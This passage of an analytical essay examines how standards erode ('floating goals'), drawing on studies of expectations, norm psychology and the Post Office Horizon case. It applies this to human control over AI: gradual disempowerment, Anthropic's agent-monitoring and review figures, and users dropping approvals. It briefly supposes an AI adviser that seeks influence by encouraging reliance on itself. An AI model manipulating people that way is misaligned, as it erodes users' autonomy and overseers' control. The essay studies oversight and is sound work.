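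Posts about weather measure surprise, which depends on what people expected. Moore and colleagues also measured how people felt, using the emotional tone of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusually cold weeks in cold seasons and unusually hot and humid weeks in hot seasons made the tone more negative. This effect persisted after five to ten years of the same weather, long after people had stopped remarking on it.

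In this case, people's predictions adjusted within about five years, but their displeasure didn't adjust at all over the period the data cover. The five-year figure describes predictions, so it would be wrong to use it as an estimate of how fast a standard erodes. Displeasure isn't quite a standard either, because people may feel bad in a heatwave due to what heat does to the body, whatever they think the weather ought to be. Storms, floods and wildfires may also be harder to get used to than average temperatures, according to the paper.

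### Inflation forecasts

Economists have surveyed people about their inflation expectations for decades. In 1946 the Philadelphia columnist Joseph Livingston began surveying economists twice a year, asking them, among other things, to forecast consumer prices. Sterman (1986), in *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models*, an early version of a 1987 article, compared these forecasts with a smoothing model.

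The model assumes that forecasters extrapolate. They form an impression of the current price level, compare it with an average of past levels, and work out how fast prices have been rising. Sterman set the time constant for the impression of current prices at 2 months, because forecasters in December had only October's figures. The average of past levels had a time constant of 12 months, long enough to remove nearly all the noise in monthly data. The forecasters took another 2 months to accept a change in the trend.

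Sterman chose all three values in advance rather than estimating them from the forecasts. He wanted to test the usual practice of modellers, who rarely have data on expectations and must set the parameters by judgement. Like the real forecasts, the simulated ones turned later than inflation and fluctuated less. But they were too high on average, and they were more accurate than the economists' own.

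Sterman concluded that the economists' forecasts were anchored to a low figure. Slower updating alone could not explain them, because longer time constants lowered the forecasts during the inflation of the 1960s and 1970s but also delayed the peaks too much and made the fluctuations too small. Adding an anchor of zero inflation with a weight of 0.2 reduced the average error by 29 per cent.

A permanent anchor of zero isn't plausible, since people would presumably notice twenty years of rising prices. Sterman let the anchor drift too, using much longer time constants of 1, 10 and 3 years and a weight of 0.25, and the error fell by a further 11 per cent. In this version the anchor had risen by 1983, which also explains why the economists kept predicting high inflation after that year, when actual inflation had dropped.

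If this model is right, a single expectation can adjust at two speeds. Most of the forecast follows the past year or so, and a smaller part follows the past decade. A researcher who tracked the forecasts for only two years after a change would mainly see the fast part and might conclude that expectations had fully adjusted. The lengths of these two periods are still assumptions that happened to work well.

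Later studies confirm that professional forecasts are sticky but suggest other anchors. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, found that forecasters of inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth anchor to their own earlier forecasts and adjust only gradually to new information. Hagenhoff and Lustenhouwer (2020), in *The role of stickiness, extrapolation and past consensus forecasts in macroeconomic expectations*, used the Livingston survey and a second survey of professionals, and found that forecasts are sticky, extrapolate too far from the latest news, and depend on the previous average forecast. The strength of each effect depends on how far ahead people are forecasting, so even one group forecasting one variable has no single adjustment time.

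Sterman also notes that some expectations change only when people are replaced. Managers who learned their trade in the fast-growing 1950s and 1960s might go on forecasting fast growth until they retire. Household surveys show a similar generational gap in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when younger Americans expected higher inflation than older ones. The young had lived mostly through inflation, while the old also remembered decades of fairly stable prices.

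A learning rule that gives each new year less weight as people get older would produce such a difference. Suppose the latest year has a weight of 3 divided by a person's age (the 3 is for illustration). The weight is then 0.1 for a 30-year-old, with a time constant of nine and a half years, and 0.05 for a 60-year-old, with a time constant of nineteen and a half years. The population's average expectation would depend on its age structure, and would keep shifting as older people with longer memories died.

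### Thirty-eight years, or four?

In principle, a modeller can estimate an adjustment time by building a floating-goal model and having a computer search for the values that best reproduce a historical record. In *Fixed and Sliding Goals in Education?* (2012), George Richardson, a system dynamicist at the University at Albany, showed how badly this method can go wrong by applying it to the decline in verbal scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

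The hypothesis was attractive because American school textbooks had become simpler over the same decades. According to research Richardson cites, the average sentence shrank from about 20 words before the Second World War to about 14. Twelfth-grade texts after 1963 used simpler wording than seventh-grade texts before 1963. Perhaps publishers had simplified their books for weaker readers, and the easier books had then made readers weaker still.

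In Richardson's model, the difficulty of school texts is the goal and the SAT verbal score is the performance. The goal moves toward the scores with an adjustment time that is estimated by computer. The gap between them leads, after a delay, to effort that raises the scores. Constant pressure to spend time on other things lowers the scores.

After more than 30,000 simulations, the computer found a version of the model that closely matched the slope and curves of the real scores over 35 years, accounting for almost 96 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.956). In this version, the goal adjustment time was 38 years, and effort responded after a delay of 17 years. Neither figure seemed absurd, since publishers might take almost two generations to change their texts, and 17 years is only a little longer than a child spends at school.

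Richardson then plotted the goal as well as the scores. The simulated texts stayed hard enough to push scores upward throughout the run. If the hypothesis had been right, their difficulty would have followed the scores down, so falling standards didn't cause the simulated scores to fall.

He traced the good fit to accidents of the model's construction. He had chosen the starting values by eye, and they happened to be almost ideal. The slow response of effort also added a second delay to the loop, which made the scores rise and fall in gentle waves around their trend. The computer had fitted those waves to the bends in the historical curve.

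To remove the waves, Richardson made effort respond faster by fixing its time constant at 5 years, then ran the search again. This time the texts followed the scores down, as the hypothesis required. But the estimated goal adjustment time dropped from 38 years to just under 4, and the fit became far worse, going from −711 to −7,434 on the computer's measure (values closer to zero are better). A compromise value of 8 years restored only a little of the curve. Richardson concluded that the subject needed a more detailed study, which would include more of how schools choose texts and more competing explanations for the scores.

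Changing one part of the model changed the estimate by a factor of almost ten. The equations for steady pressure show why this is always possible. A fully floating goal and its performance eventually fall together at the rate p·τ_S/(τ_S + τ_G). Suppose scores fall by half a point a month and the correction time is 6 months. The pressure could be 2 points a month with a goal adjustment time of 18 months, 1 point a month with 6 months, or 0.75 points a month with 3 months. If we don't know the pressure, we can't tell from the slope which of these is right.

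The goal may not have moved at all. With a fixed goal and the same correction time, performance also falls by half a point a month if the pressure grows, for example from 2 points a month this year to 3 next year and 4 the year after. The early part of a decline gives some help in telling the two explanations apart, because a floating goal takes time to start falling. But the starting values of the goal and the effort are usually unknown too. If they are fitted to the data by computer, or a modeller happens to choose them well, either explanation can match the early part.

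Observing the goal would solve most of the problem. In a steady decline, the gap between goal and performance equals the rate of decline multiplied by the goal adjustment time. In the three examples, the gaps are 9, 3 and 1.5 points, and dividing them by the rate of decline, half a point a month, gives the adjustment times of 18, 6 and 3 months. For the SAT, this calculation would require a measure of text difficulty on the same scale as the scores. Even a rougher measure could have exposed the false fit, because the computer was matching only the scores and Richardson also had data on how much simpler the texts had become.

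The speed of adjustment is also easier to measure if performance changes direction. Sterman notes that when a quantity grows steadily, every set of time constants in his model produces the same forecast, so only changes in the growth rate can reveal the time constants. Inflation rose and fell several times, which let him distinguish an anchor from slow updating. The weather study had another advantage, because it could compare hundreds of counties whose temperatures had changed by different amounts. The bank's records help only partly, because the workload varied from week to week but nobody had recorded the standard.

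### The adjustment times side by side

The number of observations it takes for a standard to adjust follows no simple rule. The lending centre's standard took about 19 weekly observations to close 63 per cent of a gap. The public adjusted to an unusual season before it had recurred five times, and companies replaced most of an old sales target after a single year's results. More frequent feedback may still help standards adjust in fewer months, but these cases differ in too many other ways to show whether it does.

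Only the bank's figure comes close to measuring how fast people lower a standard for their own work. The company targets mix ambition with prediction, and the weather and inflation figures describe only predictions. Modellers assume adjustment times of days to a year for organisations, and the longer times found for public beliefs do not independently support those values.

| Setting | What the figure describes | Adjustment time | Estimated or assumed |
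|---|---|---|---|
| London lending centre | Time that staff thought an order deserved, inferred from time spent | 18.8 weeks downward; no upward adjustment found | Estimated |
| 388 American companies | Sales targets in executives' bonus plans | About 4 to 6½ months; about a year in steadier industries | Converted from estimated weights |
| Greve's analysis of firms | The part of the goal based on a firm's own history, inferred from its behaviour | About 7½ months | Converted from the best-fitting weight |
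| American public | What people regard as ordinary weather, inferred from posts about cold weeks | A little under 5 years | Converted from estimated lags |
| Economists' inflation forecasts | Average of past prices used for extrapolation | 12 months, and 10 years for the slow anchor | Assumed |
| American schools | Difficulty of texts, in a model fitted to SAT scores | 38 years or 4 years, depending on the model | Estimated, but not identified |
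| Morecroft's growing company | Delivery delay that managers regard as traditional | 12 months | Assumed |
| Barlas and Yasarcan's improvement programme | Remembered performance, and the goal that follows it | 30 days and 10 days | Assumed |

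## Does getting used to less change what people think is right?

Most of the adjustment times found outside the workplace are for what people predict. The floating-goal model depends on what people demand, because they correct performance only as far as it falls short of that. A standard therefore erodes only if seeing less of something makes people think less is right. Psychology experiments mostly find a modest effect in that direction, but the main ones measured judgements within a session and did not follow a standard over months.

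### Predicting less and accepting less

Suppose a council decides housing benefit claims (the numbers are invented). Residents believe an official looks at 90 of every 100 refusals before the letter goes out, and they think 90 is about right. The council then buys software that can refuse claims by itself. A few years later, residents believe an official looks at only 30.

Their prediction has fallen by 60 points. If they still say that an official ought to see 90, the level they demand has not changed, and the gap that could drive a correction has grown from nothing to 60. If they now say that 50 would do, the level they demand has fallen by 40, which is the erosion in the model. If researchers asked residents only how many refusals they expect an official to check, the answer would probably be 30 in both cases. The word "expect" adds to the problem because it can mean either "predict" or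 "demand", as when a teacher expects homework on Monday.

Even when people's demands hold, low predictions can weaken their efforts to correct a shortfall. In Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations, people who thought a target was out of reach stopped working toward it. Residents who want 90 refusals checked may likewise not complain if they think the council won't listen, and their silence looks like acceptance of a lower standard. If the council found money for more officials, resigned residents would ask for them, but residents whose standard had fallen would not.

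In psychology, a descriptive norm is a belief about what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve of. A person's own view of what is right can differ from both.

### What people mean by "normal"

People mix the two kinds of norm in everyday speech. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 Americans recruited online about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to estimate the average amount, a third to give the ideal amount, and a third to say what amount was normal.

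The average for television was 4.0 hours, the ideal was 2.3 and the amount people called normal was 3.0. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. Across all 20, on a logarithmic scale, the average had a weight of 0.70 in the normal amount and the ideal a weight of 0.33.

This looks very much like the floating goal with an external standard. If we treat the ideal as E and the average as performance, w is about a third. There are several reasons not to use that figure for expectations of human control over AI.

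The weight differs greatly between quantities. The last column of this table, calculated from Bear and Knobe's averages, shows how far the normal amount is from the average amount towards the ideal amount, as a share of the distance between those two.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal | Implied weight on the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 0.72 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 0.60 |
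| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Times a person checks a phone a day | 45.3 | 13.1 | 37.2 | 0.25 |
| Students who drop out of high school | 12.6% | 3.8% | 11.1% | 0.17 |
| Middle school students who are bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 0.01 |

The ideal's weight also depends on how the researchers ask. In a second study, 101 people rated amounts from "very small" to "very large", and Bear and Knobe treated the point where ratings changed from small to large as the standard. The ideal had a weight of only 0.04 in that standard, perhaps partly because the amounts shown were always centred on the average. In a later study, 302 people saw pictures of 100 examples of a made-up hunting tool, each graded for how well it hunted. When participants gave a normal length for the tool, the ideal had a weight of 0.32 and the average only 0.23.

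These differences matter for a forecast. With an external standard of 100 and the steady pressure and correction time used earlier (2 points a month and 6 months), performance would settle at about 62 if w were 0.32, but would fall to the bottom of the scale if w were 0.04.

More fundamentally, E has to be independent of past performance, and a person's ideal may not be. Before most homes had a television, people might have given an ideal lower than 2.3 hours. Bear and Knobe measured the ideal at only one moment, so they can't tell whether it drifts.

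People can also call a bad condition normal without finding it acceptable. Participants called it normal for 27 per cent of pupils to be bullied, but the ideal was about 2 per cent, and if the rate fell to 20 per cent, presumably nobody would try to raise it again. A survey about human control should therefore avoid the word "normal" and ask separately how much control people think there is and how much there ought to be.

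### From common to right

In nine experiments, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) varied how common a behaviour was and asked people to judge it (*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*). According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched other people play a game in which each player received money and either kept it or invested it for the benefit of the group. After every round, the participants judged whether the players' choices were right or wrong and whether the players should lose money for them.

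People judged both selfish and generous choices to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players made them, but they still considered generosity better than selfishness. How common a choice was affected their judgement but did not fully determine it, as expected if the weight on an external standard is between zero and one.

More than one laboratory has found this result. *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2010) had already found that how harshly people condemn a free rider depends strongly on what the others in the group do. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people infer that common behavior is approved of, and also that approved behavior is common.

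That second inference complicates the survey evidence. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* has the largest sample, with more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours such as cheating on taxes. It reports that people tended to see the behaviours they thought common as more justified. But someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may for that reason assume that everybody does it. Still, the weaker association among more religious people hints that commonness does influence moral judgement. Commonness seems to count for less among people who have religious authority as a standard, which doesn't depend on what the neighbours do.

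In Lindström and colleagues' computer simulations, a population of people who judged behaviour by how common it was kept its moral norms stable for a time, then changed them suddenly. The floating-goal equation doesn't produce such jumps, because the standard moves towards actual performance at a rate proportional to the gap between them. If people mainly respond to what the majority does, a standard might barely move while human review falls from 90 per cent of decisions to 60, then collapse between 60 and 40. An adjustment time estimated while the standard was barely moving would be far too long for the collapse that followed.

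### Why people make the inference

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) suspected that people infer what ought to be from what is because of how they explain things. When asked why we give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think of something about roses, such as their beauty. This makes roses seem like the right flower, so it seems to follow that people ought to give them. The better explanation is that florists needed a flower they could import in bulk in February.

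In the first of five studies, 122 adults read short news items about common habits, such as one reporting that 94 per cent of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. Those who preferred explanations based on a thing's nature also tended to approve more of common habits, with a correlation of 0.30.

Tworek and Cimpian ran another study to test whether the explanations cause the approval, since a correlation can't show this. They gave about half of 267 adults a mock questionnaire full of strongly worded historical and commercial explanations. This group then rated common habits at 5.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.78 in the control group. Children aged four to seven also approved less of a custom, such as brides wearing white, if they had heard a historical explanation for it.

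Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. In Tworek and Cimpian's second study, people who preferred explanations based on the nature of a thing approved more of typical behaviour, but there was no clear link for atypical behaviour. The researchers repeated the study with 168 people, having registered the plan in advance, and the link for typical behaviour held. This time, people who preferred such explanations more strongly also disapproved more of atypical behaviour. The researchers also report a failed version in which the difference between common and uncommon behaviours was smaller. Someone else later repeated the first study with 74 people and found a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out the original figure.

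A third of a point on a nine-point scale is a small effect, and the topics were things like pizza and roses, which few people have strong views about. Still, it suggests that people who believe software decides loans because it is good at it may conclude that it should. They may be less sure if they learn that the bank introduced it in a year when it couldn't hire enough staff.

### Whose standard moves, and about what?

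The experiments so far mostly compare groups. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured the same people's views before and after telling them how common a behaviour was. This is closer to the floating-goal model, in which an existing standard moves. In six studies with 2,671 participants, people heard that either 20 or 80 per cent of others did something. Those who heard 80 per cent came to see the behaviour as more approved of and more moral, and those who heard 20 per cent came to see it as less so.

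The change was larger after hearing that a behaviour was common than after hearing that it was rare. If this holds for automation, people would approve of machines deciding before they disapproved of people deciding, and for a while they might find both acceptable.

Participants' beliefs about what other people consider moral also changed more than their own moral views did. So people could think a standard has disappeared while they still hold it themselves. Residents in the council example might each still want an official to check 90 refusals, but say nothing because they assume everyone else has stopped caring. Publishing a survey of their views could then restore some of the pressure on the council without changing what anyone thinks is right.

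The effect was also weaker for behaviour that harms someone than for behaviour that concerns fairness or convention. Taking restaurant bookings is presumably a matter of convention, and deciding to withdraw medical treatment a matter of harm. People's demands for human control may therefore erode quickly for some functions and hardly at all for others, which an average would hide. This is an extrapolation, because none of the behaviours Deutchman and colleagues studied involved handing decisions to machines. They also used online volunteers and a small number of scenarios, and they recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

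Together, the experiments support the idea that performance influences the goal. They provide little evidence of how quickly this happens, because a participant who changes an answer a minute after reading a percentage may change it back the next day. Participants are also usually told that a behaviour is common, whereas in ordinary life people have to notice it themselves. Daily experience could change a standard more than a number on a screen does, or people could get used to a practice and still think it is wrong.

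### When lowering a standard is right

A fall in a standard is not always a mistake. The Systems Thinker notes that it can be wise to change a goal that turns out to be misdirected, or to allow for unusual circumstances.

Passengers once expected every lift to have a trained operator, who closed the doors, controlled the speed with a lever and brought the car level with the floor. Hardly anyone expects this today, because automatic lifts worked. Passengers wanted to reach their floor safely, and they demand that as firmly as ever. On a graph, the change would still look like an extreme case of eroding goals, with human control and the demand for it both falling from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero.

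Even inferring that a practice is right because it is common has some merit. If thousands of buildings have run lifts without operators for years, and their owners could have gone back, the practice is probably sound. Tworek and Cimpian mention that Edmund Burke made a similar argument for long-lasting institutions. The argument is weak where people adopt a practice mainly because others have, or where those who suffer from it can't stop it. Tworek and Cimpian point out that slavery and child labour were common for most of history.

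### Telling revision from erosion

According to The Systems Thinker, the key challenge with floating goals is telling a legitimate adjustment from real erosion, but its article offers no test for this. We can mostly tell them apart by asking what evidence people had for the change, whether anyone decided on it, whether those affected would accept it, and whether it can be undone.

If a trial shows that patients do equally well when they wait two hours, a clinic has evidence that its one-hour goal is stricter than it needs to be. Missing that goal for three years is evidence only about the clinic's capacity, unless the clinic has seriously tried to meet the goal and its failure shows that the goal is impossible. The London lending centre's standard fell because the staff had been busy, and nobody had found out whether customers needed less time.

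When people decide to lower a standard, there is at least a date, a stated reason and somebody to question. The lending centre's managers couldn't have defended their lower standard, because they didn't know it had fallen. But this criterion is easy to meet for the wrong reasons. Senator Rudman openly proposed that Congress might change its deficit targets, and he did so because Congress was under pressure to meet them.

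The people affected by a lower standard can judge it properly only if they can compare it with the old one. Ore-Ida's managers might have noticed the decline in their potato snack if they had tasted the original beside the current version. People who save money from a lower standard will tend to find it acceptable, so it matters who makes the comparison. Customers can be wrong too, out of nostalgia or because they don't know what the old standard cost.

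Lowering a standard by mistake does more harm if people can't go back, though whether they can go back doesn't show which standard is better. A restaurant that shortens its cleaning routine for a month can restore it when the hygiene scores arrive. If an employer dismisses the only people who know how to do a job by hand, there may be nobody left who can meet the old standard, even if everyone wants it back, so the employer should have much better evidence before dismissing them.

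The evidence about the goal deserves the most weight of these considerations, because a committee can adopt a bad standard openly, with the consent of misinformed people, and in a form that is easy to reverse.

### Lifts and branch accounts

Automatic lifts do well on nearly all of this. Some small buildings had push-button lifts in the early twentieth century, so owners and passengers had decades to see how they performed before operators disappeared from large offices. Engineers had automated the operator's tasks one by one, with controls that level the car and interlocks that keep it from moving while the doors are open. Owners decided on each conversion and could have rehired an operator if it went badly. Inspectors still test lifts against fixed rules, and in many buildings firefighters can take over the controls with a key, so people can still take control when it is most useful.

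An elevator passenger would probably decline to have an operator again if it meant paying the operator's wages. The operators themselves would have chosen differently. The economist James Bessen found that, of some 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator was the only one that had since disappeared mainly because of automation. The loss of their jobs was a good reason to compensate or retrain the operators, but it isn't evidence that passengers needed them.

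The British Post Office's accounts are a much more doubtful case. Sub-postmasters run local branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. From 1999 it replaced their paper bookkeeping with a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, a sub-postmaster often could not find out why. Prosecutors took more than 900 of them to court, relying largely on Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could have caused such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining convictions in most of the United Kingdom.

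The courts' standard for trusting a computer fell at about the time Horizon arrived. A 1984 law required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule, and it ended in 2000. After that, courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

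The Law Commission did have some evidence about the goal itself. It argued that the rule missed the main causes of error, such as people typing in the wrong data. But it also argued that computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify, which is about how hard the standard was to meet. That complexity could also support the opposite conclusion, because errors are harder to find in a complicated system and the accused needs more protection against them.

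Parliament made the change deliberately, after a published report, so the standard did not slip unnoticed. The sub-postmasters probably wouldn't have accepted it if they had known what it could mean for them, and 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office. Parliament could quickly restore the old rule, but that wouldn't undo the years innocent people spent in prison.

The old rule might not have saved the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, so a prosecutor could perhaps have satisfied the rule with testimony from a Post Office employee who trusted Horizon. The sub-postmasters lacked access to the records and someone independent to examine them. A standard for human control that left those out would have given them little protection, however high it was set.

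## How quickly is control passing to AI, and have expectations followed?

Horizon took over one function, bookkeeping. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI took over most of the functions people now perform in the economy, culture and government. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

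Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, economies and states need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and a government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing the taxpayers, clerks and soldiers it depends on. They think we underrate the second reason because we have never seen a society without it. The closest example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

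Competition would drive the change. A company that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, so the takeover comes sooner. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that people could give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

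This argument holds even if expectations don't fall. People might keep demanding control and lose it anyway, just as performance falls under a fixed goal when the pressure exceeds what people can correct. Falling expectations would make control easier to lose, because people would stop resisting while resistance could still work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming, sometimes implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption. This is a fair complaint, since a long plateau would give institutions time to adapt. But the economic pressures would still apply to whatever AI could already do, so a plateau would limit the process more than reverse it.

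It is also hard to say how far the process has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military AI, and that control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 but gives no procedure for measuring it. It usefully distinguishes having little influence now from having lost every realistic means of regaining it, and counts only the combination as permanent disempowerment.

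### Reliance, skill and trust in equations

Researchers have begun to model parts of the process. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a person who has an AI adviser. The person does what the adviser directs with probability ε, their reliance on it, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance grows with use, though more slowly as it approaches 1, and fades with disuse.

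Suppose each use closes an invented fraction, one tenth, of the remaining distance to complete reliance. Someone who at first follows the adviser 20 per cent of the time would follow it 28 per cent of the time after one use and 72 per cent after ten. This is exponential smoothing with a target of 1. An adviser that sought influence could use its existing influence to encourage people to consult it more, and so gain more. The model leaves out people who think about the advice, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

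*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and finds, in simulations, that people keep their skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale. Above that threshold, their skills collapse and they become dependent on AI. Occasional AI failures help preserve skills by keeping people in practice, as does a rule that people must do 20 per cent of tasks unaided. The 0.85 threshold has no known equivalent in any real workplace.

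*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which AI can either weaken or strengthen people's reasoning. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) presents a system dynamics model in the strict sense, with stocks and flows. One stock is how well a soldier's trust matches what the AI can do.

Reliance, skill and trust all affect how much control people have. A floating-goal model would also include how much control they think they should have, which can change separately. A pilot may rely on the autopilot for nearly the whole flight and still insist on being able to switch it off.

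### What Anthropic has measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring actual control by tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. The most detailed figures so far are narrower. They come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and describe the company's own work.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The share Claude did not write therefore fell from perhaps 97 per cent to under 20 per cent in about fifteen months. If the decline was exponential, its time constant was at most nine and a half months. This is only a rough measure of the pace, because new technologies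 usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

The percentage depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experiments. Redwood Research doubted an earlier version of that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The 80 per cent figure covers only lines that reached production. It is probably a little low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

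In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it had reached level 5, at which AI works without people.

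Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages and other work records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and it used its own models to rate them. A model that overrated its own part in the work would inflate the shares. A constant bias would distort the rise less than the level, but the bias may not be constant, because a newer model may judge differently from an older one.

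METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since provided an outside check of sorts, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

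Outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

Elsewhere the trend is less regular. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in early 2025, 57 per cent of Claude use was augmentation, in which people work back and forth with Claude, and 43 per cent was automation, in which Claude does the task directly. Automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai by August, but augmentation was ahead again by November, according to Anthropic's later usage data. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Anthropic's Economic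 Index report of September 2025 classed 77 per cent of their use as automation.

### Writing the code and controlling it

Engineers who write no code themselves may still control it if they decide what it should do, understand what they receive, and can reject it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people move from operating a process to supervising it. Human control, meaning the share of decisions that people make or can effectively review and reverse, could therefore stay high even as the share of code they type falls to zero.

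A manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, drawing on years of shared training. Supervising an AI agent is harder in this respect, because people have to write down more of the reasons beforehand, in a form they can check later.

Whether people keep control therefore depends largely on review. At Anthropic, people write less code and review more, and the volume of code has grown so much that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Catching those bugs improves the code's quality, but it doesn't show whether a person understands the code.

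Control is hard to express as a percentage, as Anthropic's monitoring figures show. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time. A monitoring system checked their actions before they took effect. It covered more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received the 50 or so most serious. If every agent decision counts equally, people reviewed almost none of them through this channel.

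But most of those decisions were probably trivial, such as which file to open. The figures also leave out the times employees looked at the results of their own agents' work. The human share would be much higher if only decisions with serious consequences counted, but nobody has published a list of those decisions. A company could also raise its human share without giving people more meaningful control, by asking them to approve more trivial steps.

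Such approvals may give people little control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by rule of thumb. It also describes the "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control over an outcome but stays in the process to take the blame.

The conditions for this exist at Anthropic. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The waiting suggests that people still control a good deal, since agents free to act alone would not have to wait. It also gives the company a reason to remove approvals. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described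 "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

### What users do as they gain experience

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

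Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that users check every step at first, and later watch and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve everything.

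The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Some of their extra interruptions may also just replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when Claude asks for approval, but a user who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. The total number of times users stopped Claude could therefore have fallen.

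Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to go on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 turns in 100.

People may have less need to intervene as the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That looks more like justified trust than neglect, but we can't be sure without knowing how many of Claude's errors users missed, which the published data don't show. The data also compare newcomers with people who liked the product enough to use it hundreds of times, so some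 of the difference between the two groups may have existed from the start.

When businesses used Claude through their own software, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of its actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Overall, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic can't see what checks its customers carry out later.

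The shift towards automatic approval could come from a floating goal, if users came to see each reduction in checking as normal and then reduced it again. It could also come from users' growing skill and from better models. Anthropic recorded what users did, but separating these explanations would require asking users how much checking they thought was right.

### Keeping the ability to take over

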